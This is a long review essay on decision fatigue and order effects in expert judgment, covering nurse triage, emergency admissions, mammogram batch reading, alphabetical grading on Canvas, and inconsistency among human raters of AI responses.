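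The factor of 22, for example, comes from the overlapping shifts, where the more tired nurses gave urgency ratings that were 0.07 points higher on average, almost two standard errors from zero in the predicted direction. If the fatigue hypothesis instead predicts modest effects, mostly below a *d* of 0.2, a rough calculation from the published estimates gives a Bayes factor of about 1.4 in favour of fatigue, which is hardly evidence either way. Under a similarly modest assumption, the other test in the overlapping shifts favours no effect by only about 2 to 1, but the two tests around breaks still favour no effect by at least 10 to 1.

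The credible intervals are a better guide to what the study found. Andersson and colleagues wanted to be able to detect a *d* of 0.2, about half the size of an effect in an earlier study by Persson and colleagues. In that study, surgeons scheduled an operation for about 40 percent of the orthopaedic patients they saw first in a half-day shift and about 20 percent of those they saw last. No interval in the table reaches 0.2. The highest plausible effect on urgency is a *d* of about 0.10, equivalent to rating one call in seven a level higher. This is strong evidence against a large effect, but a small one remains possible.

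The researchers also acknowledge that fatigue may have weaker effects, or effects that depend on the setting. They studied one organisation, where software guides nurses through callers' symptoms and may limit the effect of fatigue on their decisions. They did not ask the nurses how tired they felt. They still think general concerns about decision fatigue should have little influence on health policy without evidence about the particular workplace.

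Their tests also provide little evidence about accuracy or noise, because each call received only one rating and nobody established the correct one. A tired nurse's ratings could become noisier without much changing the average urgency or how often the nurse chose their usual rating.

The Swedish study's comparison around breaks used about as many calls as the whole Scottish study, so the Scottish result is harder to dismiss than the studies' total call counts suggest. The studies also measured different outcomes: same-day referrals in Scotland and ratings on a five-level scale in Sweden. But the Swedish team fixed its hypotheses and rules in advance, and its estimates around breaks went in the opposite direction from decision fatigue, so it is hard to treat the Scottish pattern as a general feature of telephone nursing.

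Andersson and colleagues also looked at how long calls lasted, without predicting whether fatigue would make them longer or shorter. Calls were slightly longer just before a break than just after one, which could mean that tired nurses think more slowly. But calls were slightly shorter at the end of a shift than at the start, which could mean that tired nurses ask fewer questions. The researchers could have presented either difference alone as a finding about decision fatigue.

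### Many patients at once

Words like "workload" can refer to several things. *Time on shift* is how long someone has been working, and the *decision count* is how many decisions they have made. *Simultaneous load* is the number and difficulty of the cases they are handling at once. A doctor in the first hour of a shift may be tracking eight patients but have made few decisions. Ten hours later, the same doctor may have made hundreds of decisions and have only one patient left.

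The Swedish study compared nurses who differed in both time on shift and number of decisions made, so it could not separate the effects of the two. The number of cases a nurse handled at once hardly varied, because nurses take one call at a time. It also hardly varies for someone who labels AI responses one pair at a time, however long the session.

In an emergency department, how much a physician has to handle at once can change a lot within an hour. Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking versus Doing*, studied 76,001 visits to a university hospital in San Francisco between mid-2017 and mid-2019, using records of every order and note, timed to the second. Physicians usually took the next patient from a list, starting with the most urgent and those who had waited longest, and saw only the main complaint and the urgency score beforehand.

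Handel and colleagues measured load in three steps:

1. They predicted how much work each patient would require, using only information from before a physician took the case, such as age, complaint and vital signs. The prediction combined the expected number of orders, time spent on notes and consultations with specialists.
2. Whenever a physician acted on a patient's case, they identified all the other patients that physician had dealt with in the previous 90 minutes of the shift.
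3. They added up the predicted work for those other patients.

Using predicted rather than actual work avoids circularity. Otherwise, a physician who orders many tests for everyone would seem to have a high load because of that habit. The measure doesn't record how strained anyone felt. It is mostly a headcount, since the number of patients explains 86 percent of its variation and their complexity explains the rest.

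The main analysis compared each physician with themselves at different loads, for patients with the same complaint and urgency score. It also controlled for hour of the day, time since the shift began, time until it ended, and load earlier in the shift. The results therefore reflect current load more than tiredness that builds up over the day.

When their load was in the top fifth, physicians ordered 9 percent more diagnostic tests at a time than when it was in the bottom fifth. Orders for the 25 most common tests rose by nearly a fifth, while orders for rarer tests fell by about a sixth. Load had no detectable effect on medication orders. Handel and colleagues suggest that physicians with less attention to spare order the standard tests instead of working out which special one the patient needs. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that tired doctors would order *fewer* tests, which again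 shows that a theory needs to specify the kind of strain it covers.

The study's best-known figure is that the same physicians were 28 percent more likely to admit a patient to the hospital when their load was in the top tenth than when it was in the bottom tenth. If the 28 percent is relative to the average admission rate of 24 percent, the gap is roughly 6 or 7 percentage points.

The researchers explain this with a model in which each piece of information halves the range of possible diagnoses. Admitting a patient insures against giving the wrong treatment, so it is more attractive when the diagnosis is uncertain. In the model, having one fewer piece of information doubles the best level of admission. A physician with less time to think will therefore admit more patients without making a logical error.

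### How far to trust the 28 percent

Handel and colleagues measured load differently for admissions than for tests. Because several moments in a visit can influence the decision to admit, they used the physician's highest load during the whole visit. This could inflate the effect, because load has more chances to peak during a longer visit. If complicated patients stay longer and are also more likely to need a hospital bed, high maximum load and admission will be correlated even if load doesn't influence the physician.

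The analysis controlled for the patient's complaint and urgency score, but these can't capture everything a physician discovers later. The results for tests also suggest that the choice of measure matters. Physicians ordered 42 percent more tests per visit in the top tenth for maximum load than in the bottom tenth, far more than the 9 percent difference based on load at the time of each order. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a visit can include several rounds of orders and the maximum-load comparison uses more extreme groups, but long visits would produce a gap in this direction.

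Handel and colleagues, however, estimated that patients whom physicians admitted only because of high load were about half as likely as the average admitted patient to have the second-highest urgency score, and had fewer abnormal vital signs. This makes it less likely that the high-load group was simply sicker on arrival. It doesn't rule out the possibility that some patients seemed fairly well at first but turned out to have a complicated problem.

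Load may not be an extraneous influence on the decision to admit, because that decision depends on the care available as well as on how sick the patient is. Load doesn't change the patient's illness, but a physician with seven other patients may be unable to check on someone every half hour. A ward where nurses can do so may then be the right place, even for a patient who could have stayed in a quieter emergency department.

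A department-wide shortage of beds would also give physicians a reason to move patients out, but it is an unlikely explanation. Handel and colleagues found that the department was over 80 percent full in fewer than 10 percent of the cases they checked, and that it was about as crowded when individual physicians had a high load as when they had a lower one. The physician's own lack of time could still be relevant to a good decision.

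It is also unclear whether the extra admissions were mistakes. Maximum load had almost no effect on whether patients returned within 30 days. This could mean that the extra stays were unnecessary, or that they made up for less careful care in the emergency department. Handel and colleagues had too little data on deaths to tell which.

If the estimates are causal, better scheduling could help. The researchers simulated assigning each new patient to the physician with the lowest current load, without adding staff. In the simulation, the admission rate fell from 23.8 to 22.2 percent, and tests per visit fell from about 4.6 to 3.8. These results also rely on maximum load, so they may be too optimistic for the same reason as the 28 percent figure.

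### The pace of decisions

Two shifts with the same decision count can also feel very different if the decisions are steady in one and come in bursts in the other. Hieber and colleagues separated the two in an intensive care unit by following five physicians through 38 twelve-hour shifts. An observer recorded 17,953 decisions, or about 470 per shift, most of them small ones such as stopping a routine medicine. The researchers measured how unevenly the decisions were spread with this formula:

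burstiness = (standard deviation − mean) / (standard deviation + mean)

The mean and standard deviation refer to the number of decisions in each five-minute interval. The result is −1 if every interval contains the same number, and it approaches 1 as the decisions become concentrated in a few intervals.

Making 72 more decisions over a shift was associated with a score about 2 points higher on a fatigue questionnaire that runs from 10 to 50. This fits the idea that making more decisions is tiring. But average fatigue scores hardly changed between morning and evening, and moods were better on shifts where work came more in bursts. The worst fatigue and mood scores came from quiet, steady shifts, which appeared to be the least demanding.

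The study had only five physicians, so one unusual person could account for much of this. One consultant had an average evening fatigue score of about 31, while the other four averaged between 11 and 19. The results, which the researchers call exploratory, don't show whether the physicians' decisions got worse. After each shift, the physicians made three treatment decisions about a written case. They were less certain of their answers after shifts with more interruptions, but the data were too sparse to show whether busy shifts made them more cautious.

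## Mammogram readers and the order of the batch

Breast screening offers a better test of expert judgment than the intensive care unit, where physicians made hundreds of decisions a shift but nobody established which decisions were wrong. Specialists called readers go through long batches of mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide which women to recall for further tests. About one woman in 100 has cancer. In England, two readers judge each woman's images, so researchers have two verdicts on the same case. Biopsies show which recalled women had cancer, and cancers that appear over the next three years reveal some of those the readers missed.

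Attention might also fade when people search hundreds of images for something rare. Psychologists call this decline in detection over a long watch the *vigilance decrement*. It concerns noticing things, whereas decision fatigue concerns choosing between options. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, trace the idea to the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had air force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. They got worse after half an hour. Rules meant to prevent such lapses now usually limit airport staff to 20 or 30 minutes of watching baggage scans without a break.

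### Reading the batch backwards

In England, two readers normally go through a batch of mammograms in the same order. If both lose concentration toward the end, they will be least attentive to the same women's mammograms. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether readers would detect more cancers if the second reader went through the batch in reverse order.

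The CO-OPS trial covered 1,194,147 women, 46 screening centres and 360 readers. Just before a reader opened a batch, software randomly chose whether each of the two readers would see it forwards or backwards. The two readers therefore went in the same direction for half of the batches and in opposite directions for the other half. Readers knew their own direction but not whether it matched their colleague's. When the two disagreed about a woman, a third reader or a group made the final decision.

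| Outcome | Opposite order | Same order | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.87% | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| Woman recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.02) |

Earlier records from eight centres had suggested that having the two readers work in opposite orders might reveal five more cancers per 10,000 women. The trial narrowly rules out a benefit of that size, because the upper limit of its confidence interval is about four. Two problems could have hidden a smaller benefit. Readers did not follow the planned order for 13 percent of the women in the opposite-order group, and in 30 of the centres the second reader could look up the first reader's decision. But opposite orders did not help in the other 16 centres either, where the second reader could not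 do this.

### What the null result rules out

The trial provides clear evidence about the effect of reversing the order, but much weaker evidence about whether readers get worse during a batch. Suppose each reader catches 90 percent of cancers in the first half of a batch but only 70 percent in the second half, and a woman is diagnosed if either reader catches her cancer. If both readers use the same order, they both miss 1 percent of cancers in the first half (10 percent of 10 percent) and 9 percent in the second, or 5 percent on average. If they use opposite orders, they both miss 3 percent throughout (10 percent of 30 percent).

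With the order reversed, the readers would therefore catch only 2 more of every 100 cancers, even though each reader's performance drops sharply. About one woman in 100 has cancer, so that is two more cancers detected per 10,000 women, well inside the trial's margin of error. This example assumes that all cancers are equally hard to see and that the readers' mistakes are unrelated, but it shows how a large decline could go undetected in the main comparison.

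Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also ran a more direct test that they had not planned in advance, comparing how often the first reader caught a cancer at each position in the batch. The odds at the 40th case were 0.987 times the odds at the first, with an interval from 0.929 to 1.048. The interval allows for a fall of up to about 7 percent, compared with 22 percent in the example. The comparison between positions is convincing because the reading direction was random, so a woman at one end of the list was as likely to come early as late.

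However, these batches were fairly short. Forty cases take 20 to 30 minutes to read, and in laboratory studies the vigilance decrement usually takes 25 to 35 minutes to develop fully. The researchers also had no record of how tired the readers felt or how many hours they had worked that day.

### Fewer recalls, about as many cancers

The share of women whom individual readers wanted to recall did fall during a batch, from 6.4 percent at the first position to 4.6 percent at the 40th. For their 2024 follow-up, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues combined batches that a reader had examined without a break of at least 20 minutes into sessions of up to 200 women. They also added the cancers diagnosed within three years of screening.

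In their model, the recall rate fell from 4.66 percent at the start of a session to 3.99 percent at the 40th woman and 3.24 percent at the 200th. Readers also sped up, from an average of 74 seconds per woman to 55. The same trends appeared whether readers went through the batch forwards or backwards, so differences between the women can't explain them. The trends also appeared in sessions of every length, so they probably didn't arise only because faster readers worked for longer.

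The researchers found no significant change in the detection of cancer and concluded that accuracy improves with time on the task. They estimated that every five extra cases multiplied the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998, with an interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. But over 200 cases, that compounds to a fall of about 8 percent in the odds, with an interval from a fall of 21 percent to a rise of 3 percent. Detection may therefore have declined a little over a session, though it clearly did not collapse.

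A small decline would match the results from Norway. In *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. After adjustment, radiologists correctly flagged 4.0 cancers per 1,000 readings at the 10th position in the batch and 3.6 at the 200th, a fall of 10 percent. False positives fell from 5.4 to 3.9 percent of readings.

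The unadjusted Norwegian figures show a much steeper drop, from 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings in the first three positions to 3.8 after the 66th. Much of this drop is probably due to suspicious cases being read early. Backmann and colleagues think that radiographers or the first reader sometimes told another radiologist about a suspicious case, and that radiologist then read it straight away. Cases read on their own had a rate of 47.7 cancers per 1,000. The researchers left the first three positions out of their models, but the order wasn't randomised, so some of this effect may remain. They also counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had flagged it, which leaves out cancers that both overlooked.

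### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

A reader may miss more cancers because they have raised their *threshold*, which is how suspicious an image has to look before they flag it, or because they have become worse at telling women with cancer from women without it. Researchers separate these causes using the *hit rate*, the share of women with cancer whom the reader flags, and the *false alarm rate*, the share of women without cancer whom the reader flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. If the reader stops seeing the images properly, the hit rate can fall with no drop in false alarms to offset it.

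Two formulas from signal detection theory measure these changes:

ability to tell the groups apart (d′) = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

threshold (c) = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

*z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. At the 10th position, the Norwegian radiologists had a hit rate of 88.6 percent and a false alarm rate of 5.2 percent. At the 150th, these were 85.9 and 4.1 percent. By these formulas, d′ was about 2.8 at both positions, while the threshold rose from 0.21 to 0.33. The radiologists seem to have told the groups apart equally well throughout but required stronger evidence later. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found the same pattern in England and think a change in threshold explains both countries' results better than a vigilance decrement does.

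Whether the higher threshold is an improvement depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm. At the 150th position in a batch, Norwegian radiologists raised about 110 fewer false alarms per 10,000 readings than at the 10th, and caught about three fewer cancers, some of which the second reader would have found. The researchers calculate that recalling women in England at the rate seen at the end of a long session, rather than at the start, would spare 28,400 of the 2 million screened each year from needless tests. They treat one reader's verdict as final, so the real number would probably be smaller.

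Unexpectedly, readers raised more false alarms after a break, without a clear gain in detection. Their recall rate started at about 5 percent after at least eight hours away from the task, and at about 4.7 percent after a break of 20 minutes or more. The researchers recommend letting readers work through up to 200 cases without interruption if they wish.

The words "if they wish" mean that readers chose when to stop, so those who felt their attention slipping could take a break before it affected the data. The late positions in the batch would then come mainly from readers who still felt alert, which would be another case of selective dropout. A clinic that required everyone to read 200 cases in a row might get worse results.

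The freedom to stop may also help explain why the laboratory findings did not carry over. Mackworth's observers could not pause the clock or go back to a jump they had missed, while a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has finished with it. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 608 publications on the vigilance decrement but only four earlier studies of people doing their real jobs, one of which was the Norwegian study. Of the other three, the wartime radar report found a decline, but a later study of 16 radar operators did not. In the third, airport screeners who could work for up to an hour, with breaks when they wanted them, detected as many simulated threats as those limited to 20 minutes.

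### When there is almost nothing to find

A searcher's threshold also depends on how common targets are. Searchers miss more targets when targets are rare, as they are in cancer screening, in airport security and sometimes in checks of AI output for failures. This is called the *low-prevalence effect*. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested it with an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of images with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent, the share of targets people missed rose from 7 to 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

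Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect among radiologists at a large hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload, slowly enough that cancer was still present in only about 1 percent of cases. Each test case went to one of 14 radiologists. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours, in which half of the women had cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent of the same cancers in the session. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

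False alarms were less common in the clinic, at 20 percent compared with 27 percent, but this difference could be chance. A higher threshold would lower both hits and false alarms, but it may not be the whole explanation. By the formulas above, d′ was about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the session. If only the threshold had changed, false alarms in the clinic should have fallen to about 10 percent. Fifty healthy cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but the two settings did differ in more than the number of cancers. In the session, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues point out that a perfect comparison is impossible, since radiologists would notice at once if half of their ordinary patients had cancer.

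Laboratory studies can vary how often targets appear while holding everything else constant. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers set a much higher threshold for reporting one (a standardised difference of 1.80), but d′, a measure of how well they could distinguish targets from non-targets, showed no reliable change. The true shift in threshold is probably smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects, which can be a sign of publication bias. The shift was also larger when searchers learned after every image whether they had been right. Readers in a clinic don't get feedback that quickly, so laboratory experiments may exaggerate the shift that occurs there.

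### A sensible rule that misses cancers

Raising the threshold when targets are rare can be reasonable. Suppose a faint shadow is ten times as common in images with cancer as in images without it. If half of the women have cancer, a woman with this shadow has a 91 percent chance of having it. If only 1 percent have cancer, her chance is 9 percent, although her image looks the same. A reader who wants to make the fewest errors should flag her in the first group but not in the second. In the second group, this reader will raise few false alarms but will miss every cancer that shows up only as a faint shadow.

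Counting errors equally makes little sense in screening, because a missed cancer can be fatal, while a false alarm usually means anxiety and further tests. If a woman has a 9 percent chance of cancer, the reader should flag her if missing a cancer is more than about ten times as bad as a needless recall. Evans and colleagues similarly describe the low-prevalence effect as probably adaptive in everyday life but potentially harmful in medical screening.

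The odds of cancer also give readers no reason to raise their threshold for recall during a session. Cancer is no rarer at the 200th image than at the first, and most batches of 35 contain none, so an experienced reader learns almost nothing new from a run of healthy images. A woman's place in the list is therefore an irrelevant influence on whether she is recalled, even if the later threshold is the better one. When both readers start from the same end of the list, both are unusually ready to recall the women at that end. Having the two readers work in opposite orders could spread needless recalls more evenly, although the trial found no change in their total.

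Researchers have also tried to lower the threshold deliberately. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a short burst of images with many targets, and feedback on each answer, made people more willing to report targets afterwards. A clinic could try something similar by mixing known cancers into the normal workload, which would also show how many cancers its readers miss. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting such cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

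## Graders working through a class list

In the mammogram trial, software randomly chose the direction in which each reader went through a batch, but most university grading software uses a fixed order. Canvas, the most widely used online course system in the United States and Canada, lists submissions alphabetically by surname, so a grader who starts at the top reaches Adams long before Zimmerman. Its three largest competitors use the same order, and the four systems together have over 90 percent of the market.

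In *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, Pei, Wang and Li tested whether a submission's place in the grading order affects its mark. They obtained more than 30 million records of human grading at the University of Michigan from 2014 to 2022. They kept about 10 million after excluding attendance marks, pass-or-fail assignments and assignments whose graders averaged less than five seconds per submission. Their main analysis of position uses 4.4 million of these, from graders who marked between 5 and 60 submissions for an assignment.

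Assignments have different scales, so the researchers measured how far each mark was from that assignment's average, in standard deviations (SD). They controlled for the grader and for the student's previous grades, gender, ethnicity and other characteristics. Marks fell steadily as graders worked through the list. The 51st to 60th submissions graded received marks 0.21 SD lower than the first ten.

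Students graded later also got harsher comments. Pei and colleagues scored the comments with language models and found that those on the 51st to 60th submissions were 0.14 standard deviations more negative and 0.08 standard deviations less polite than those on the first ten. These students were also 0.3 percentage points more likely to ask for a regrade.

### Separating position from surname

Student demographics differ between the two ends of the alphabet. Asian students accounted for 31 percent of submissions from students with surnames from U to Z, but only 14 percent of those from A to E. For international students, the figures were 25 and 8 percent. If graders were prejudiced against certain names, or if the groups had different preparation, marks could change along an alphabetical list even if position had no influence.

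Some graders ignore the default order. For each queue, Pei and colleagues calculated the correlation between the alphabetical order of the surnames and the order in which the grader marked the work. They called the order alphabetical if the correlation was above 0.8, as it was in over 40 percent of queues, and quasi-random if it was between −0.2 and 0.2, as it was in about 20 percent. A smaller group of graders worked from Z to A. This variation let the researchers compare how students with similar surnames did under each order.

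Students with surnames from A to E received marks 0.016 SD higher when graded in alphabetical order than in quasi-random order, while students from U to Z received marks 0.017 SD lower. The text of the draft gives figures ten times as large, but its table and graph both show the smaller ones. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Keeping up with the Joneses?* (2024) puts the effect at about 0.3 points in each direction on a 100-point scale, a gap of 0.6. When graders worked from Z to A, students at the end of the alphabet gained and those at the start lost. Neither prejudice against certain names nor a difference in ability can easily explain a gap that reverses with the order of grading.

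In the draft's figures, students with surnames from U to Z had the highest average marks of any group, but the default alphabetical order took away most of their lead. After controls, they scored 0.046 SD above students from A to E in quasi-random order and about 0.013 SD above them in alphabetical order. A university that compared only average marks by surname would have found no sign that these students were losing out. The figures also contradict The Hechinger Report, an education news site, which wrote that these students "consistently received lower marks even among similar students".

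The surname gap was clearer in the social sciences and humanities than in engineering, medicine and science, where graders may have less room for judgment. Marks fell with position in all five areas. The data come from one university, and in 2024 the study was still under revision at the journal Management Science.

### Two estimates of different sizes

The surname gap is smaller than the fall in marks along the queue would suggest. In an alphabetical class of 30, nearly all the students from A to E are among the first ten, and nearly all those from U to Z are among the last ten. The position estimates imply a difference of 0.08 SD between the first and last ten places, but the measured surname gap is only 0.033 SD. Smaller classes and queues that only roughly follow the alphabet could explain part of the shortfall. The rest may be because something other than position lowers the marks of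 late submissions.

The table shows how far marks fell compared with the first ten submissions, in SD.

| Place in the queue | All submissions | Without the latest 10% to arrive | Quasi-random order | Z to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–20 | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| 21–30 | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| 31–40 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| 41–50 | −0.15 | −0.12 | −0.18 | −0.25 |
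| 51–60 | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.26 | −0.33 |

Grades fall more steeply in the two groups where graders departed from the default order. Tiredness alone doesn't easily explain why the order would matter so much. Graders who choose their own order may differ from the rest, or may end up grading weaker work last.

"Quasi-random" only means unrelated to the alphabet. A grader who marks work as it comes in will reach the late submissions last, and these tend to be weaker. In *[Speedgrader] Randomize submissions*, a post on a Canvas user forum, an instructor argues that sorting by submission date puts the most competent work first. Pei and colleagues controlled for the order in which students submitted and excluded queues that closely followed it. They also repeated the analysis without the last 10 percent of submissions, which made the fall somewhat smaller. But a grader might also put off a confusing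 essay or start with a favourite student, and controlling for submission time doesn't account for that.

Another weakness of the records is that when a grader changed a mark, the researchers used the time of the latest change to determine the submission's position. Suppose a student whose essay was third in the queue complains a week later and the grader adds two points. The essay now counts as the last one in the queue, and it comes with a complaint. So although late grading can lead to complaints, a complaint can also make a submission count as late. Graders also revise marks without any complaint. In *Randomizing SpeedGrader ABC's*, another forum post, a former instructor recalls going back midway through grading to adjust the scores of earlier submissions.

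Surnames offer a better test, because a complaint can't change a student's name. Students with surnames from A to E were 0.03 percentage points less likely to request a regrade when grading was in alphabetical order than when it was in quasi-random order. The increase for students from U to Z was smaller still and could have been due to chance. Pei and colleagues interpret the complaints as evidence that grading gets less accurate, and say this holds after controlling for the mark, but their table does not list the mark among the controls. That control matters because students complain more readily about a low mark than a high one, whether or not it is fair. The evidence that marks fall later in the grading order is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they become less accurate.

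### Lower marks without fatigue

Pei told the university that he and his colleagues suspect fatigue, but they did not measure tiredness. Graders who weren't tired could produce the same trend, because after 20 essays they know the common mistakes and may spot more of them. In that case, the early students got too much credit. The Hechinger Report mentions another possibility from the study, that graders who have given a string of high marks become stricter to avoid grade inflation. Contrast with the previous essay is a less likely cause, since it would raise some marks and lower others throughout the queue.

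Standards can also shift as graders learn what the class can do. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, Wang and Pananjady (2022) asked 240 online workers to score five items of different quality one at a time, with two workers randomly assigned to each of the 120 possible orders. The two weakest items got lower scores the later they appeared, while the best item got somewhat higher ones. The researchers suggest that people avoid extreme scores at first because something better or worse may follow, and use more of the scale once they know the range.

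Something similar could lower the average mark in a class. A strong essay that would get 95 at the start of the queue can't score much higher later, but a weak one can drop from 70 to 60. The average would then fall even though the grader had become better at telling the essays apart. Comparing the trends for strong and weak students could test this. A tired grader who marks everyone more harshly should lower both groups' marks, whereas a grader using more of the scale should mainly lower the weak students' marks. The averages Pei and colleagues report don't distinguish between these explanations.

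### Oral exams in Lausanne

In *Hungry Professors?*, Bergonzoli, Bieri and colleagues (2024) studied 14,658 oral exams that 76 law professors at the University of Lausanne graded between 2018 and 2021. The administration assigned the time slots centrally, so the professors did not choose the order of students, which the researchers consider effectively random. Grades ran from 1 to 6, with 4 as the pass mark.

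The apparent decision fatigue almost disappeared when Bergonzoli and colleagues controlled for the programme. Without that control, each later place in the day's order was associated with a grade 0.0048 points lower, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. With it, the trend shrank to 0.0001 points per place. Undergraduate exams had longer lists than master's exams, so the late places contained a larger share of undergraduates, who got lower grades, particularly in their first year. The Canvas study avoids this problem because it compares each mark with the average for the same assignment.

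With controls for the student, professor, exam and date, the Lausanne estimate was a *rise* of 0.0010 points per place, with a standard error of 0.0014. Over 20 places, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.04 SD to a rise of about 0.08 SD. This excludes the fall of 0.08 SD that the Canvas position estimates imply over the same distance, but just includes a fall of 0.033 SD, the size of the surname gap. Both studies could be right, because talking to a student for a few minutes is different from reading the fortieth essay on the same question.

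Bergonzoli and colleagues conclude that the order of exams does not affect grades, but they found a statistically significant rise of about 0.009 points with each exam before the lunch break. The hungry-judge theory predicts the opposite. After the break, grades drifted slightly downward. The grades also showed no sign of the alternation that other researchers found in the decisions of asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. If anything, high grades tended to follow other high grades.

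### The same essay with a different photograph

Neither of these studies had a second grader mark the same work in a different position. Experiments on other kinds of grading bias use identical work. *Bias in grading* (Malouff and Thorsteinsson, 2016) combined 20 experiments with 1,935 graders in total. Malouff describes the typical design in an interview with Vukovic, *The Research Files Episode 23*. Every grader marks the same few essays, some good and some bad, but a random half of the graders also receive irrelevant information about the supposed author, such as a photograph, an ethnic background or a record of poor earlier work. The other half receive none, or a more favourable version.

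On average, the information shifted marks by 0.36 SD, which Malouff estimates at four or five points out of 100. This is about seven times the surname gap in the Canvas data. The comparison is a little unfair to these graders, because the researchers picked information they expected to cause bias. Still, a student's reputation could matter much more than their position in the grading order. Malouff and Thorsteinsson recommend anonymous marking, which would remove the influence of reputation but not the effect of position, unless the software also changed the order.

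Graders also disagree for ordinary reasons. Malouff recalls giving a very high mark to the thesis of a student who had done well in his course, and the second marker then pointed out errors he had missed. Neither this anecdote nor the Canvas records can show how often this happens or how far apart two markers usually are, so we can't compare the 0.6-point gap with the usual disagreement between markers. The gap would probably be too small to notice in a single essay mark. A second marker would not remove it if both markers worked down the same alphabetical list.

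### How a default turns noise into bias

Suppose the marks in a class of 21 fall by 0.03 points with each place in the grading order, so that the last student gets 0.6 points less than the first, and that the choice of marker raises or lowers each mark by about 5 points for reasons unrelated to the student. On a single assignment, the 0.6 points hardly matter compared with the luck of getting a generous marker.

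Now suppose each student hands in 100 assignments. If the order is random every time, everyone's average place is close to the middle, and the typical effect of position on a student's average shrinks to about 0.02 points. The effect of the marker shrinks from 5 points to 0.5 if markers vary independently. But if the order is always alphabetical, its effect is a bias, which does not average out as noise does. The last student's average is still 0.6 points below what the first student would get for the same work. A hundred assignments is realistic, since the Michigan data contain about 200 human-graded entries per student.

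Losing 0.6 points on every assignment lowers a student's average by 0.6 points, however many assignments there are. The Hechinger Report suggests that these penalties add up and could eventually turn an A-minus into a B-plus, but the final grade changes only if the student was already close to a boundary. *First come, better served*, an article in Tulane University's student newspaper, The Tulane Hullabaloo, puts the effect of alphabetical grading at no more than 0.004 points of a student's cumulative grade average. If that is right, few students will ever notice it, but it is still unfair because the same students are marked down each time for a reason unrelated to their work.

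This is also easy to fix. After seeing a draft of the study, the company behind Canvas added an option in May 2024 to grade in random order, according to The Hechinger Report. But alphabetical order is still the default, and graders have to find the new option in the settings. Canvas already let them sort by submission date, but they used that order for less than 0.5 percent of the submissions in the study. The Boston College Center for Teaching Excellence suggests that instructors vary the order themselves, for example by grading the first assignment from A to Z, the second from Z to A, and the third from the middle of the alphabet.

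Pei got the idea for the study from machine learning, where people also label long series of items but usually see them in random order. A labelling tool that always put one model's responses at the end of the session could lower that model's ratings, just as grading in alphabetical order on Canvas lowers the marks of students whose surnames come late in the alphabet. Shuffling would spread the penalty across all the models, but the responses rated last would still be penalised.

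## Unstable answers in the ratings used to train AI models

Few researchers have tested whether people who rate AI systems are as changeable as some of the judges and graders in earlier studies. Ghafouri and colleagues made the most detailed attempt, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They reanalysed two public datasets that other researchers had collected for other purposes, and argue that many of the ratings don't reflect a preference at all.

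The first dataset, PRISM, contains conversations between people and chatbots. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and asked each to hold six conversations. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. The model with the highest score continued the conversation and offered two alternative answers at each turn.

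The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). The study deliberately included many borderline requests. The raters in both datasets were online workers taking part in academic research, so their ratings may differ from those a company collects to train its own models.

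### Identical answers with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the same person scored two similar pieces of content at least 15 points apart. By this rule, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 percent) were inconsistent. They also report that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56 percent of his or her pairs.

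The 56 percent is probably misleading. It appears to come from a much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs, or roughly 31 per person, and people rarely send a chatbot the same message that often. But a person who sends six opening messages and gets four answers to each produces 36 pairs of answers to the same message. If most of the pool consists of such pairs, the figure mainly reflects differences between the answers, since a careful rater could reasonably give a good answer 80 and a bad answer to the same question 40.

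This problem doesn't affect 44 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, in which the message, the answer and the model were all identical. Their scores still differed by 35 points on average. But the researchers selected only pairs whose scores differed by at least 15 points, and they acknowledge that this can't show how common instability is. Nobody has reported how many identical answers received nearly the same score.

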